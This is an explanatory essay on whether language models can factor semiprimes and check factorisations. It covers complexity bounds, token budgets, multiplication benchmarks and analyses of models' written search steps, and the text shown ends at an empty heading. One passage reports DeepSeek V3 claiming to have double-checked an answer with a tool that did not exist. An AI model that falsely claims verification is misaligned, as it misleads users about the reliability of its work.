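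This equivalence is proved, although the construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that written steps add power when each internal value has a fixed number of bits. When the precision grows with the logarithm of the length, this result depends on the conjecture that TC0 does not contain every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Few theorists doubt this, but if TC0 turned out to equal P, a single pass with enough padding could do everything that a polynomial-length chain of thought can.

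Multiplication, division and primality testing are all in P, so a transformer can fully check a proposed factorisation of a number of any length in polynomially many written steps. Unless factoring is also in P, no amount of training will produce a transformer that can factor every number in polynomially many steps. A model can still use a slow method such as trial division if it can write for long enough.

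### A token budget for trial division

Suppose that a model spends 20 tokens on each trial division, enough to write the divisor, the quotient and the remainder for a number of this size. The table shows how many tokens it would need to try every prime up to the square root, and how many it would need to check the answer by schoolbook multiplication, allowing a generous 20 tokens per digit product.

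| Digits in the semiprime | Tokens to find the factors, worst case | Price of those tokens | Tokens to check the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,400 | $0.13 | 180 |
| 8 | 25,000 | $1 | 320 |
| 10 | 190,000 | $8 | 500 |
| 12 | 1.6 million | $63 | 720 |
| 20 | 9.1 billion | $364,000 | 2,000 |

The prices assume $40 per million output tokens, the rate given in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest public model. Length limits become a constraint before cost does. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a context window (the total text the model can take into account) of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same output limit and a window of one million tokens. Both companies have since released successors to these models.

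At 20 tokens per division, a 128,000-token reply has room for 6,400 divisions, enough to test every prime up to about 64,000 and so factor any number up to about 4 billion. A worst-case ten-digit semiprime would need a second reply, and a worst-case twelve-digit one would exceed the context window. Software could get around the window by restarting the model with a note of the last prime it tried, since trial division needs no other memory, but the model would still have to generate just as many tokens for the divisions.

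These estimates are for the worst case, and typical searches are shorter. If someone picks two six-digit primes at random, the search has an even chance of ending within about 600,000 tokens, which is still several times the output limit. But the estimates assume that the model can list the primes in order. A model that tries every number not divisible by 2 or 3 would need about 333,000 divisions in the worst case for a twelve-digit semiprime, rather than 78,498.

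Pollard's rho takes around a thousand steps to factor a twelve-digit semiprime. If each step took 300 tokens, because it involves squaring and dividing long numbers, the total would be about 300,000 tokens, a fifth of the worst case for trial division. Whether a factorisation fits within the output limit therefore depends on the method. For a six-digit semiprime, even a complete search by trial division takes less than 3 per cent of the permitted output, so the limit cannot explain a failure there.

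### Why small numbers test learning

The main objection to applying the theorems to actual models is that TC0, like P and NP, concerns inputs of growing length, so it places no limit on how a transformer handles four-digit numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves note in the 2022 paper that transformers might easily solve the supposedly impossible problems when the input is small. Zhang and colleagues drew on these theorems to explain GPT-4's mistakes about primes, but they asked it about numbers such as 9,677 and 10,733.

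For numbers of any fixed length, a model could store the answers. The table it would need is small for short numbers but grows very quickly with length.

| Both primes below | Number of primes | Pairs of distinct primes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 168 | 14,028 |
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 754,606 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 | 45,998,436 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | about 3.1 billion |

Each entry needs only the smaller factor, since division gives the larger one. For primes below 10,000, the table takes about 11 bits per entry, or roughly one megabyte in all, a tiny fraction of the size of a model with billions of parameters. For primes below a million, it takes about 17 bits per entry and 6.5 gigabytes in all, as much as a small language model. To memorise the table, the model would also have to be trained on every entry, or on enough of them to infer the rest.

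A transformer could also factor a small number in one pass without having stored the answer, by testing all 25 primes below 100 in parallel. Each test is a division that doesn't depend on the others. This is impractical for long numbers, because the number of primes to test grows exponentially with the number of digits, but 8,633 needs only 25 blocks of circuitry. No theorem prevents a network of ordinary size from giving 89 and 97 immediately, so when a model fails on such a number, the failure is evidence about what it learned in training rather than a result of its architecture's limits.

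The theorems about what transformers can do have a different weakness, which is that they don't show what transformers will learn. They prove that suitable connection strengths exist, usually by constructing them by hand. Training starts from random strengths and adjusts them to predict text, and it is not guaranteed to arrive at a circuit for long multiplication. Some constructions would also be fragile in practice. The 2025 padding theorem uses attention that selects only the best-matching tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a real transformer can approximate this at a fixed length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

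The upper limits are more robust than the constructions because they hold for every setting of the weights, including any that training might find. An upper limit can explain why all models of a certain kind fail on long enough inputs, while a construction can only show that success is possible. Finding out whether a given model multiplies accurately enough to check a factorisation requires testing it.

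## Can language models multiply well enough to check a factorisation?

A computer can reliably confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633 with one multiplication. A language model working unaided has to calculate the product itself, and language models have long made mistakes in multiplication. A model can check a factorisation this way only if it can multiply the factors correctly.

### Accuracy by length

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), a study of how transformers handle tasks made up of many small steps, includes an early test of multiplication. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59 per cent of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4 per cent of pairs of four-digit numbers (cited in Patil, Kumar and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). On those figures, GPT-4 could hardly have checked the four-digit factors of an eight-digit semiprime by multiplying them.

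Small models still show this steep fall when they can't write out the steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small open models for 16,991 products, including those of every pair of two-digit numbers, and limited each answer to ten tokens. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent of the two-digit products right and 2.6 per cent of the three-digit ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 67 per cent right when both numbers had at most two digits, and 26.5 per cent when both had three. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more right overall than the 2B version (61 per cent against 56), so a bigger model isn't always better at this.

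Digit count alone is a rough guide to difficulty, because zeros make multiplication easier. For example, 4,000 × 2,000 is little harder than 4 × 2. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) therefore uses a measure called "arithmetic load", which is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of digits that are not zero. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 89 × 97 and 10 × 10 = 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Across models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and xAI, accuracy was often close to zero once the load passed 100. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, so the errors did not come from misreading the question.

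Errors that build up over many small operations would produce this kind of fall. If each operation fails independently with probability p, a multiplication that takes N operations is correct with probability (1 − p)^N. With a failure rate of 1 per cent per digit product, a two-digit multiplication (four digit products) succeeds 96 per cent of the time, a four-digit one 85 per cent, and a nine-digit one only 44 per cent. To get nine-digit multiplications right 99 times in 100, a model can make only about one mistake in 8,000 digit products, and it must also add them up correctly. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that even addition became much less accurate in every frontier model they tested as the numbers grew longer, mostly because the models misaligned digits or missed carries.

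### What written steps buy, and what they cost

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models from 2025 on 500 multiplications, with numbers of up to about 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use calculators or code. They tested some models twice, once with reasoning turned down or off and once with it turned up.

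| Model | Correct with little or no reasoning | Correct with full reasoning | Mean tokens per product, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | not tested | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

GPT-5 went from about one correct answer in seven to nearly all correct, but it used thousands of tokens on a single multiplication. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 digit products, or 1,620 tokens at the 20 tokens each assumed in the trial division budget above. GPT-5 averaged more than five times that, although the test included many shorter numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the most tokens but had the lowest score with full reasoning, so using more tokens didn't guarantee a better result.

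The published scores are not split by length, but we can estimate the length at which models start to fail from how Kreitner and colleagues chose the numbers. They drew the total number of significant digits in the two factors evenly from 2 to 34. A model that got every product right when the total was eight digits or fewer, and every other product wrong, would score 21 per cent. Without reasoning, models scored 14 to 23 per cent, about what one would expect if they could handle three or four digits per factor and failed beyond that. This is only a rough estimate, because real models fail more gradually.

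The test compared only the first 15 significant digits, but to confirm a factorisation, the product of the factors must match the original number in every digit. The models' written reasoning looked like hand calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that the closed models, such as GPT-5, used a tool without showing it, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

Looser marking can make a model look like a good checker when it isn't. Patil and colleagues ran a multiplication test that allowed written steps and accepted any answer within 0.5 per cent of the true one. Two models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 100 per cent up to eight digits per factor. By that standard, 17 × 509, which is 8,653, would pass as a factorisation of 8,633.

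In another of their tests, the models had to add up many separate single-digit products, much as in long multiplication. All seven models always answered correctly with up to 12 products and never with 30. Patil and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture sets this limit. GPT-5's results count against that, because multiplying two nine-digit numbers already requires 81 single-digit products. The limit is more likely specific to the models they tested, none of which wrote the very long chains of thought that GPT-5 did.

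The newest accuracy figures by number length come from an informal check, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), in which each model attempts seven fixed multiplications five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. A year earlier, no model had solved the nine-digit product.

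Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because the original answer key was wrong. The true product is 121,932,631,112,635,269. The marking program was written in JavaScript, which stores ordinary numbers of that size only in multiples of 16, so it rounded the expected answer. A model that gave the exact product in 2025 could have been marked wrong. The update corrects the key, but the older models were not retested. Any program that checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic also stops being exact once the product passes about 16 digits.

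Another weakness of the seven products as a test is that a model may have seen some of them in its training text, because they have eye-catching factors such as 123,456,789. The page also records that DeepSeek V3 claimed to have "double-checked" one of its answers against a reliable computational tool that did not exist. A model's statement that it has checked a product is therefore not evidence that it did any multiplication.

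The scores without reasoning may already be out of date. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without a chain of thought, by comparing its successes with the time people need for the same tasks. The result agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. The same team had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Astra can therefore probably multiply longer numbers without a chain of thought than the models of 2025 could, but these results don't show how long those numbers can be.

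### Why the middle digits are hard

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from one column of digit products plus whatever the column to its right carries over. Write the digits of the two factors from right to left as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, express the rule for column k as

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \right\rfloor.$$

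Here ĉ_k is the column's running total, c_k is the digit to write down, and r_k is the carry. For 89 × 97, the units column is 9 × 7 = 63, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 6. The tens column is 8 × 7 + 9 × 9 = 137, and adding the carry makes it 143, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 14. The hundreds column is 8 × 9 + 14 = 86, which gives the first two digits of 8,633.

Longer factors put more digit pairs in the middle columns, and each column also depends on all the columns to its right through the carries. The table shows the number of digit pairs in each column of a four-digit by four-digit product, and what a small transformer learned when Bai and colleagues trained it the ordinary way, on only questions and answers.

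| Digit of the answer | Digit pairs in its column | Pairs that can affect it | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 | Learned early |
| Tens | 2 | 3 | Learned early |
| Hundreds | 3 | 6 | Learned later |
| Thousands | 4 | 10 | Never learned |
| Ten thousands | 3 | 13 | Never learned |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | 15 | Never learned |
| Millions | 1 | 16 | Never learned |
| Ten millions | 0 | 16 | Learned early |

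The leading digit is among the easiest to learn because an estimate usually gives it, even though it looks like the worst case in the third column. The product 8,331 × 5,015 is a little over 8,000 × 5,000, or 40 million, so it starts with a 4. Estimating doesn't give the thousands digit, 9, so a network has to combine ten digit products and carry correctly three times to get it.

Training adjusts the network in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error a little. Such steps immediately improve its predictions of the outer digits. After that, the network Bai and colleagues trained stopped improving, with about 81 per cent of its individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of its whole answers. A model with 12 layers instead of 2 stopped improving at the same point.

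### A network that did learn

The same two-layer design reached 100 per cent accuracy on four-digit products with a different training method, implicit chain of thought, developed by Yuntian Deng and colleagues. At first the training examples include the written steps, which for 12 × 34 are 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. Each round of training removes a few more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer are left. As the steps disappear, the network has to compute them internally.

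Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network works. In its first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current text position, without writing it out. For each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the products needed for that column from the positions where they are stored. For the hundreds digit, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the products that determine the carry.

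Two further experiments support this account. Using a linear formula, the researchers could recover the running total ĉ_k much more accurately from the successful network's internal values than from those of the network that had failed. They also trained a new network without written steps but with an extra penalty for getting these running totals wrong, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. So two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, as one might expect of a problem in TC0, but ordinary training doesn't find the solution.

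Bai and colleagues say that making the model bigger does not fix that failure, but they also cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent, far above 1 per cent. Kreitner and colleagues found that the order of the training examples makes a large difference. They trained networks of 117 million parameters to multiply numbers of up to about 15 digits, starting with easy products and moving on to harder ones. With one token per digit and no written steps, a network trained this way got 78 per cent of products exactly right. Without that ordering, it got about half as far into the answer before its first wrong digit.

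How the text was split into tokens also affected the score. It was 29 per cent when tokens could hold up to three digits, as in most of the large models they tested, and 98 per cent when a single token held the whole number in binary.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the layout. On a single line of text, the digits that must be combined are far apart. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, each column of the sum becomes a diagonal, and a cell needs to exchange information only with its neighbours. A network that works on this grid needs just 321 parameters. This explains the difficulty well, but it is little help to a chatbot, which receives the factors as a line of text and has to build any such grid itself.

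The wrong answers of ordinary models also suggest that they learn some parts of a product better than others. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B's incorrect products missed the true value by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. The network that Bai and colleagues analysed also separated even and odd digits in its internal representation.

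### Checking without multiplying

A model that can work out only the rough size and last digit of a product can reject many false factorisations, even though it cannot multiply. People have long used three such shortcuts.

The size test multiplies rounded factors. It rejects 8,633 = 89 × 197 because 90 × 200 is 18,000, which is far too large. The last-digit test multiplies only the units digits, which is enough to reject GPT-4's 13 × 745 for 9,677. The third test, casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9. Every power of ten leaves remainder 1, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 8,633 add up to 20, which leaves 2. The factors 89 and 97 leave 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56 also leaves 2, so 89 × 97 passes. The factors 17 and 509 leave 8 and 5, and 8 × 5 = 40 leaves 4, so 17 × 509 fails even though its product is close to 8,633 and has the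 right last digit.

About one wrong product in 24 passes both the last-digit test and the remainder test, if wrong products are spread evenly over the possible results. This estimate assumes that neither the number nor any proposed factor is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, as is true of any product of primes above 5. The last digit must then be 1, 3, 7 or 9, so one wrong product in 4 matches by chance. The remainder after division by 9 must be 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8, so one in 6 matches. The two matches are close to independent because 9 and 10 have no common factor. For example, 79 × 107 is 8,453, which is the wrong product but passes both tests because it ends in 3 and leaves remainder 2, as the number being factored does.

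With these odds, the shortcuts score very well. The table assumes that half of the proposals are correct and that the wrong ones are random products of this kind. The last two rows describe a model that multiplies the factors and accepts the proposal only if its result matches. These rows use GPT-5's two scores from the table above.

| Method | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Overall accuracy |
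|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit only | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Last digit and remainder | 100% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Multiplying, right 14.2% of the time | 14.2% | nearly 100% | about 57% |
| Multiplying, right 97.8% of the time | 97.8% | nearly 100% | about 99% |

A model can therefore reach 98 per cent without multiplying at all, far more than GPT-5 would have got by multiplying without reasoning. The two approaches also fail in opposite ways. Shortcuts never reject a correct factorisation but let some false ones through. A model that multiplies badly rejects correct factorisations, because its own wrong product will rarely happen to equal the number in question. (This assumes that the model works out the product independently, and doesn't just copy the number it was given.)

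The shortcuts catch nearly all careless wrong proposals. But replacing 97 with 107 leaves the last digit of the product unchanged, and swapping two digits within a factor never changes its digit sum. Swapping the tens and hundreds digits of a nine-digit factor changes the product by less than one part in 100,000, and the result still passes the last-digit test and casting out nines, so catching the error takes something close to a full multiplication.

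Combining enough shortcuts gives an exact check. A product that leaves the same remainders as 8,633 after division by 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 can differ from it only by a multiple of 90,090, so any such product below 90,090 must be 8,633 itself. Adding the nine primes from 17 to 47 as divisors extends this to all numbers of up to 18 digits. Finding each remainder takes only a short division by a one- or two-digit number, which a model could write out one digit at a time.

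Checking a single proposed factor requires division rather than multiplication, and the models Kreitner and colleagues tested were mostly no better at division than at multiplication. GPT-5 got 91.4 per cent of divisions right with full reasoning and 6.6 per cent with minimal reasoning. But those questions required long decimal quotients, and it is much easier to check whether dividing 9,677 by 13 leaves a remainder.

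### How long can the factors be?

The results suggest that the strongest models of mid-2026 can check factors of up to about nine digits, and so semiprimes of up to 18 digits, without tools if they write out their steps. The evidence at the top of this range is thin because it consists only of fifteen correct answers from three models, all to the same famous product, with no record of how much reasoning they used or whether they had tools. GPT-5's score of 97.8 per cent on multiplications of many different lengths makes the nine-digit limit plausible. Without written steps, the models of 2025 were probably reliable only up to about three digits per factor, and the small open models were not reliable even at two.

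Multiplying much longer factors runs into the limits on output. The average product in the test by Kreitner and colleagues requires roughly 100 single-digit multiplications, so GPT-5 used nearly 90 tokens for each one. At that rate, it could multiply two factors of about 38 digits each in a reply of 128,000 tokens. Multiplying the two 309-digit primes behind a 2,048-bit RSA number would take more than eight million tokens, and GPT-5 would make about twenty errors if its errors were spread evenly.

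There is no curve of exact accuracy against number length for the models of late 2026, measured on random primes rather than famous numbers and with tools verifiably switched off. A second curve should test GPT-6 Astra without written steps, since the older figures probably understate what it can do. Multiplication scores measure checking only indirectly. A direct test would give a model finished equations, half of them false, in which the stated product matches the true one in size, last digit and remainder after division by 9.

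## How well do language models factor small numbers, and what do their written steps show?

In 2019, David Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind published an early large test of neural networks on school mathematics, with separate modules for topics such as arithmetic, algebra and probability. Recognising primes and listing prime factors were among the modules on which their networks did worst. The wrong answers could still look sensible. Asked for the prime factors of 235,232,673, their transformer gave 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487. The correct factors are 3, 13, 19 and 317,453. The transformer's answer included all three small factors, but the other three numbers do not divide 235,232,673. Its six numbers multiply to 278,772,351, which has the right length and first digit but the wrong last digit.

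### Small numbers and small factors

A more recent test, in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), uses much smaller numbers. The paper presents a library of over 100 reasoning tasks for which a program generates the questions and checks the answers. In the factorisation task, a model given 656 must reply 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41. The numbers range from 2 to 1,000 in the easy setting and from 1,000 to 5,000 in the hard setting.

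Neither setting is limited to semiprimes, and most of the numbers have a very small factor. The table shows what each range contains, and therefore the expected mix of numbers given to a model if every number is equally likely to be chosen.

| Kind of number | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Composite and divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 77% | 77% |
| Prime | 17% | 13% |
| Product of two primes above 7 | 6% | 10% |
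| Product of three primes above 7 | None | 1% |

After finding a small factor, the model may still have to check whether the remaining number is prime, as with 4,502, which is 2 × 2,251. But no number up to 5,000 requires trial division by any prime above 67, the nineteenth prime, so even the hardest question in the hard setting takes less searching than 8,633. Memorisation is also possible, because the easy setting has only 999 possible factoring questions and the hard one about 4,000. Stojanovski and colleagues nevertheless say that generating questions by program ensures that no two are identical.

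A number's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to factor when small factors are allowed. Trial division needs only ten divisions to factor 177,750, which is 2 × 3² × 5³ × 79, because each success makes the remaining number smaller. It needs 65 divisions for the semiprime 178,097, which is 313 × 569 and almost the same size. If a test mixed the two kinds of number and reported one accuracy for "six-digit numbers", that accuracy would mainly reflect the proportion of each kind.

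Stojanovski and colleagues chart each model's score on each task and report that the best reasoning models were accurate on most of the easy ones. Their main comparison averages scores across all the tasks. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 63.5 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 59.5 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested as models without special training in reasoning, averaged 41.5 and 40.3 per cent. These averages also cover geometry, Sudoku and Rubik's cubes, so they show that reasoning models did better overall but don't measure factoring alone.

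### Tests that come close to factoring

Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, begins by asking whether language models can find the prime factors of a number such as 999,999,999 (3⁴ × 37 × 333,667), but includes no factorisation among the test's 100 questions. The closest are 25 questions on whether a number is prime, which a model can answer yes or no. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, appear to report the same test runs, which began on 30 December 2024, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence.

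Both papers also include the game of 24, which resembles factoring in that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The player must combine four given numbers with the four basic operations to make 24. For example, a solution for 2, 4, 6 and 6 is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. The five models scored 74 to 95 per cent on the arithmetic and primality questions but 10 to 73 per cent on this game. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the game, but its score fell to 27 per cent on a harder set.

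Rahman and Mishra conclude that search is the bottleneck in the game of 24. Their finding is weak evidence about factoring small numbers, because trial division is a far more orderly search. The game has no natural order of candidates and no obvious place to stop, so a model could play it badly and still factor four-digit semiprimes reliably.

A model's score may depend on code, even if the model was told not to use any. In the first study, the researchers used the companies' ordinary web applications and did not forbid code, so some correct verdicts on primes may have come from a program. For a follow-up in June 2025, they told the models not to use coding tools. This was enough for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and for DeepSeek R1, but the researchers had to switch off the coding feature for OpenAI's o3.

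*Artificial Intelligence in Number Theory* (Saraeb, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, on a benchmark of 30 topics, including Fermat's factoring method. For each topic, the model had to describe an algorithm and answer a calculation question, and it received each question with nine different hints. For every question, the model scored 0.95 or more with at least one hint, and the best single type of hint gave an average score of about 0.89.

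These figures do not measure factoring accuracy. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the hints, although Saraeb then reviewed them to make sure they did not give the answers away. Picking the best of nine hints after seeing the results also raises the score. Another small language model, ToRA-7B, marked the answers, although multiplying each pair of factors would have shown whether it was right.

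Some newer tests do check the multiplication exactly, but they are designed for agents, models that can work through long tasks and use software. One task in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) is to find two factors, p and q, of a number n, along with a number m whose cube leaves a given remainder after division by n. The proof checker Lean confirms that p × q = n and that m has the required property. It accepts any factors above 1, prime or not. An agent that can run code can easily factor small numbers, so the test becomes whether a model can devise a better algorithm, as in Epoch AI's unsolved challenge.

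### The missing comparison

A short search found no study that tests a current model on both finding the factors of a set of semiprimes and checking proposed factors of the same semiprimes, so it found no published value for these models' generation-verification gap in factoring. It also found no figures for how accurately any general model of late 2026 factors numbers of different lengths unaided. Results from networks trained only to factor can't replace these measurements, because O'Donoghue and colleagues found that their networks behaved roughly like a learned brute-force search, while a chatbot has been trained on text about many factoring methods and can write out their steps.

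Multiplication scores and token limits suggest where factoring should become difficult. A complete search for the factors of a six-digit semiprime fits easily within the output limit, and in 2025 GPT-5 already did much harder arithmetic reliably when it reasoned at length. Current reasoning models should therefore be able to factor most six-digit semiprimes unaided. For ten-digit semiprimes, trial division would strain the output limit, and the result would depend on whether the model chose a faster method. These are inferences, but a direct test would be easy to run. The experimenter would choose random semiprimes of each length with no small factors, actually disable the model's tools, and ask it to find factors in one session and judge proposed factors in another.

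### Trial division, line by line

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) asked models to write their searches in a fixed format, because accuracy alone cannot show whether a model skipped the right prime, got a division wrong or never searched. In the factoring task, a STATE line gives the number left to factor. An ATTEMPT line gives that number, a candidate prime, and True or False. For 8,633, a correct record would start with STATE(8633), continue with 23 attempts marked False, and then mark the attempt with 89 True. A program can check each line with one division. The prompt forbids code and includes a worked factorisation of 44,460.

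The factoring record printed in full comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Asked to factor 177,750, it correctly divided by 2 to get 88,875 and then by 3 to get 29,625. To test 3 again, it added the digits of 29,625, got 24, and correctly concluded that the number was divisible by 3. But when it divided, it got 9,841.5 instead of 9,875.

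The model noted the conflict and tried again. It worked out that 3 × 9,841 is 29,523, which leaves 102, but then wrote that 102 isn't divisible by 3, although it is 3 × 34. It followed this incorrect calculation instead of the correct shortcut and moved on from 3. It then divided by 5 three times and reached 237, which is 3 × 79. Because it had already moved past 3, it tried 7, 11, 13 and every further prime up to 79, which divided 237 to give 3. It recorded 3 as a factor too.

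Lu and colleagues use this record as their example of an execution error, meaning a wrong calculation within a sound search. However, the final answer was wrong because of a later recheck, not the wrong division. The search had recovered the missing 3, since the attempts marked True are 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 79 and 3, which multiply to 177,750. The model wrote down the correct answer, 2 × 3² × 5³ × 79, but then rechecked its steps, wrongly concluded that 3 appeared only once, and gave the final list as 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 79.

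That list multiplies to 59,250, a third of the number. Under the paper's definitions, this is an unfaithful conclusion, because the final answer doesn't match the steps before it. The model reviewed its divisions at length but never multiplied its factors together. A rough estimate of the product would have shown that something was missing.

The search also went further than necessary, since the square root of 237 is about 15.4 and a correct search could have stopped after 13. The model wrote this in its second pass but still continued to 79. The worked example in the prompt may have encouraged this, because it tests 19 by dividing by 13, 17 and 19. The extra 16 divisions helped here, because the model had wrongly ruled out 3 and would have reported 237 as prime if it had stopped at 13.

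Lu and colleagues chose this single record from one small model to illustrate a mistake, so we can't infer from it how often such mistakes occur. But it shows that a model can search successfully for factors and then give a false factorisation. Someone who saw only the final list might conclude that the model couldn't find the second 3.

### What can go wrong in a search

Lu and colleagues call a search systematic if every step follows the rules of the problem, the search reaches a solution, and no step is unnecessary. They name eight ways models fall short of this. Only one of their eight main examples is about factoring, but most of the errors have a clear counterpart in factoring.

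| Error | Counterpart in factoring | Task in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | Trying 1 as a prime factor | Counting letters |
| Procedure omission | Skipping 89, or stopping at 83 | Finding maximum values |
| Incorrect backtracking | Little scope, since trial division never retraces its steps | Listing permutations |
| State revisitation | Testing 7 again after it has failed | Game of 24 |
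| Infinite self-loop | Testing the same few primes until the tokens run out | Game of 24 |
| State staleness | Dividing 60 again after reducing it to 30 | Clustering points |
| Execution error | Getting a remainder wrong | Factoring |
| Unfaithful conclusion | Finding a factor and leaving it out of the answer | Game of 24 |

Testing 7 twice only wastes a few tokens, but a model that skips 89 will miss the factorisation of 8,633 unless it carries on to 97. A loop can use up the whole token budget, as it did when Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing the game of 24, repeated the same few attempts about 90 times and gave no answer.

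To show why small lapses matter, Lu and colleagues use a search through a branching tree. At each branching point the model overlooks one of the two branches with probability p_w, along with everything that lies beyond it. With d decisions between the start and a solution, and m solutions in the tree, they give the chance of finding at least one solution as

$$p_s = 1 - \left(1 - q_w^{\,d-1}\right)^m, \quad \text{where } q_w = 1 - p_w.$$

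The term $q_w^{d-1}$ is the chance that the model keeps the whole path to one particular solution. If it keeps the right branch 99 per cent of the time at each step, that chance is 91 per cent at a depth of 10, 61 per cent at 50 and 14 per cent at 200. With ten solutions, the model almost always finds at least one at a depth of 50, but its success rate falls to 77 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 500. A model that sometimes drops correct branches could therefore look perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions. The formula exaggerates this effect somewhat because it treats the ten solutions as independent. Solutions in the same tree often share branches, so a model that overlooks a shared branch loses several solutions at once.

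The formula doesn't carry over directly to trial division, where the model tries candidates in a single sequence and omissions don't compound. When factoring 8,633, a model can skip 7 without harm, because 7 isn't a factor. It fails only if it skips 89. A model that overlooks one prime in a hundred at random will therefore miss the smaller factor of a semiprime 1 per cent of the time, whether that factor is the tenth prime or the ten-thousandth.

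False acceptances compound because the model has to reject every prime before the right one. The table gives the chance that it rejects them all correctly when the smaller factor is the largest prime of its length.

| Digits in the semiprime | Primes to reject | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 79% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 167 | 19% | 85% | 98% |
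| 8 | 1,228 | almost 0 | 29% | 88% |
| 10 | 9,591 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 38% |

A model can catch a false acceptance by multiplying the claimed factors, such as GPT-4's 13 × 745 for 9,677. It can then resume the search, having lost little time. Multiplication can't reveal a factor that the model skipped, but if the model has been told that the number is a semiprime, reaching the square root without finding a factor shows that it has made a mistake.

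The only accuracy curve in the paper is for a different task, listing every distinct ordering of a set of numbers, some of them repeated. Lu and colleagues measured the share of orderings found by six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That share fell for every model as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. Every skipped ordering is an error in that task, whereas skipping a candidate divisor of a semiprime usually does not affect the answer, because nearly all candidates fail to divide it. The curve is evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 failed to keep track of their position in long lists, but it does not show how many candidates they could test before they stopped factoring correctly.

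Faster factoring methods need fewer steps, but a mistake does more damage. A wrong remainder in trial division affects only one prime, whereas each value in Pollard's rho depends on the one before it, so a mistake breaks the pattern of repeats and wastes much of the earlier work. Pollard's rho consists largely of squaring a number and taking the remainder. *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptographic skills, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both got a small calculation of this kind wrong, giving an incorrect remainder for 44² divided by 187 (the correct remainder is 1,936 − 1,870 = 66). Factoring a twelve-digit semiprime this way involves much longer numbers.

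### Six consecutive primes

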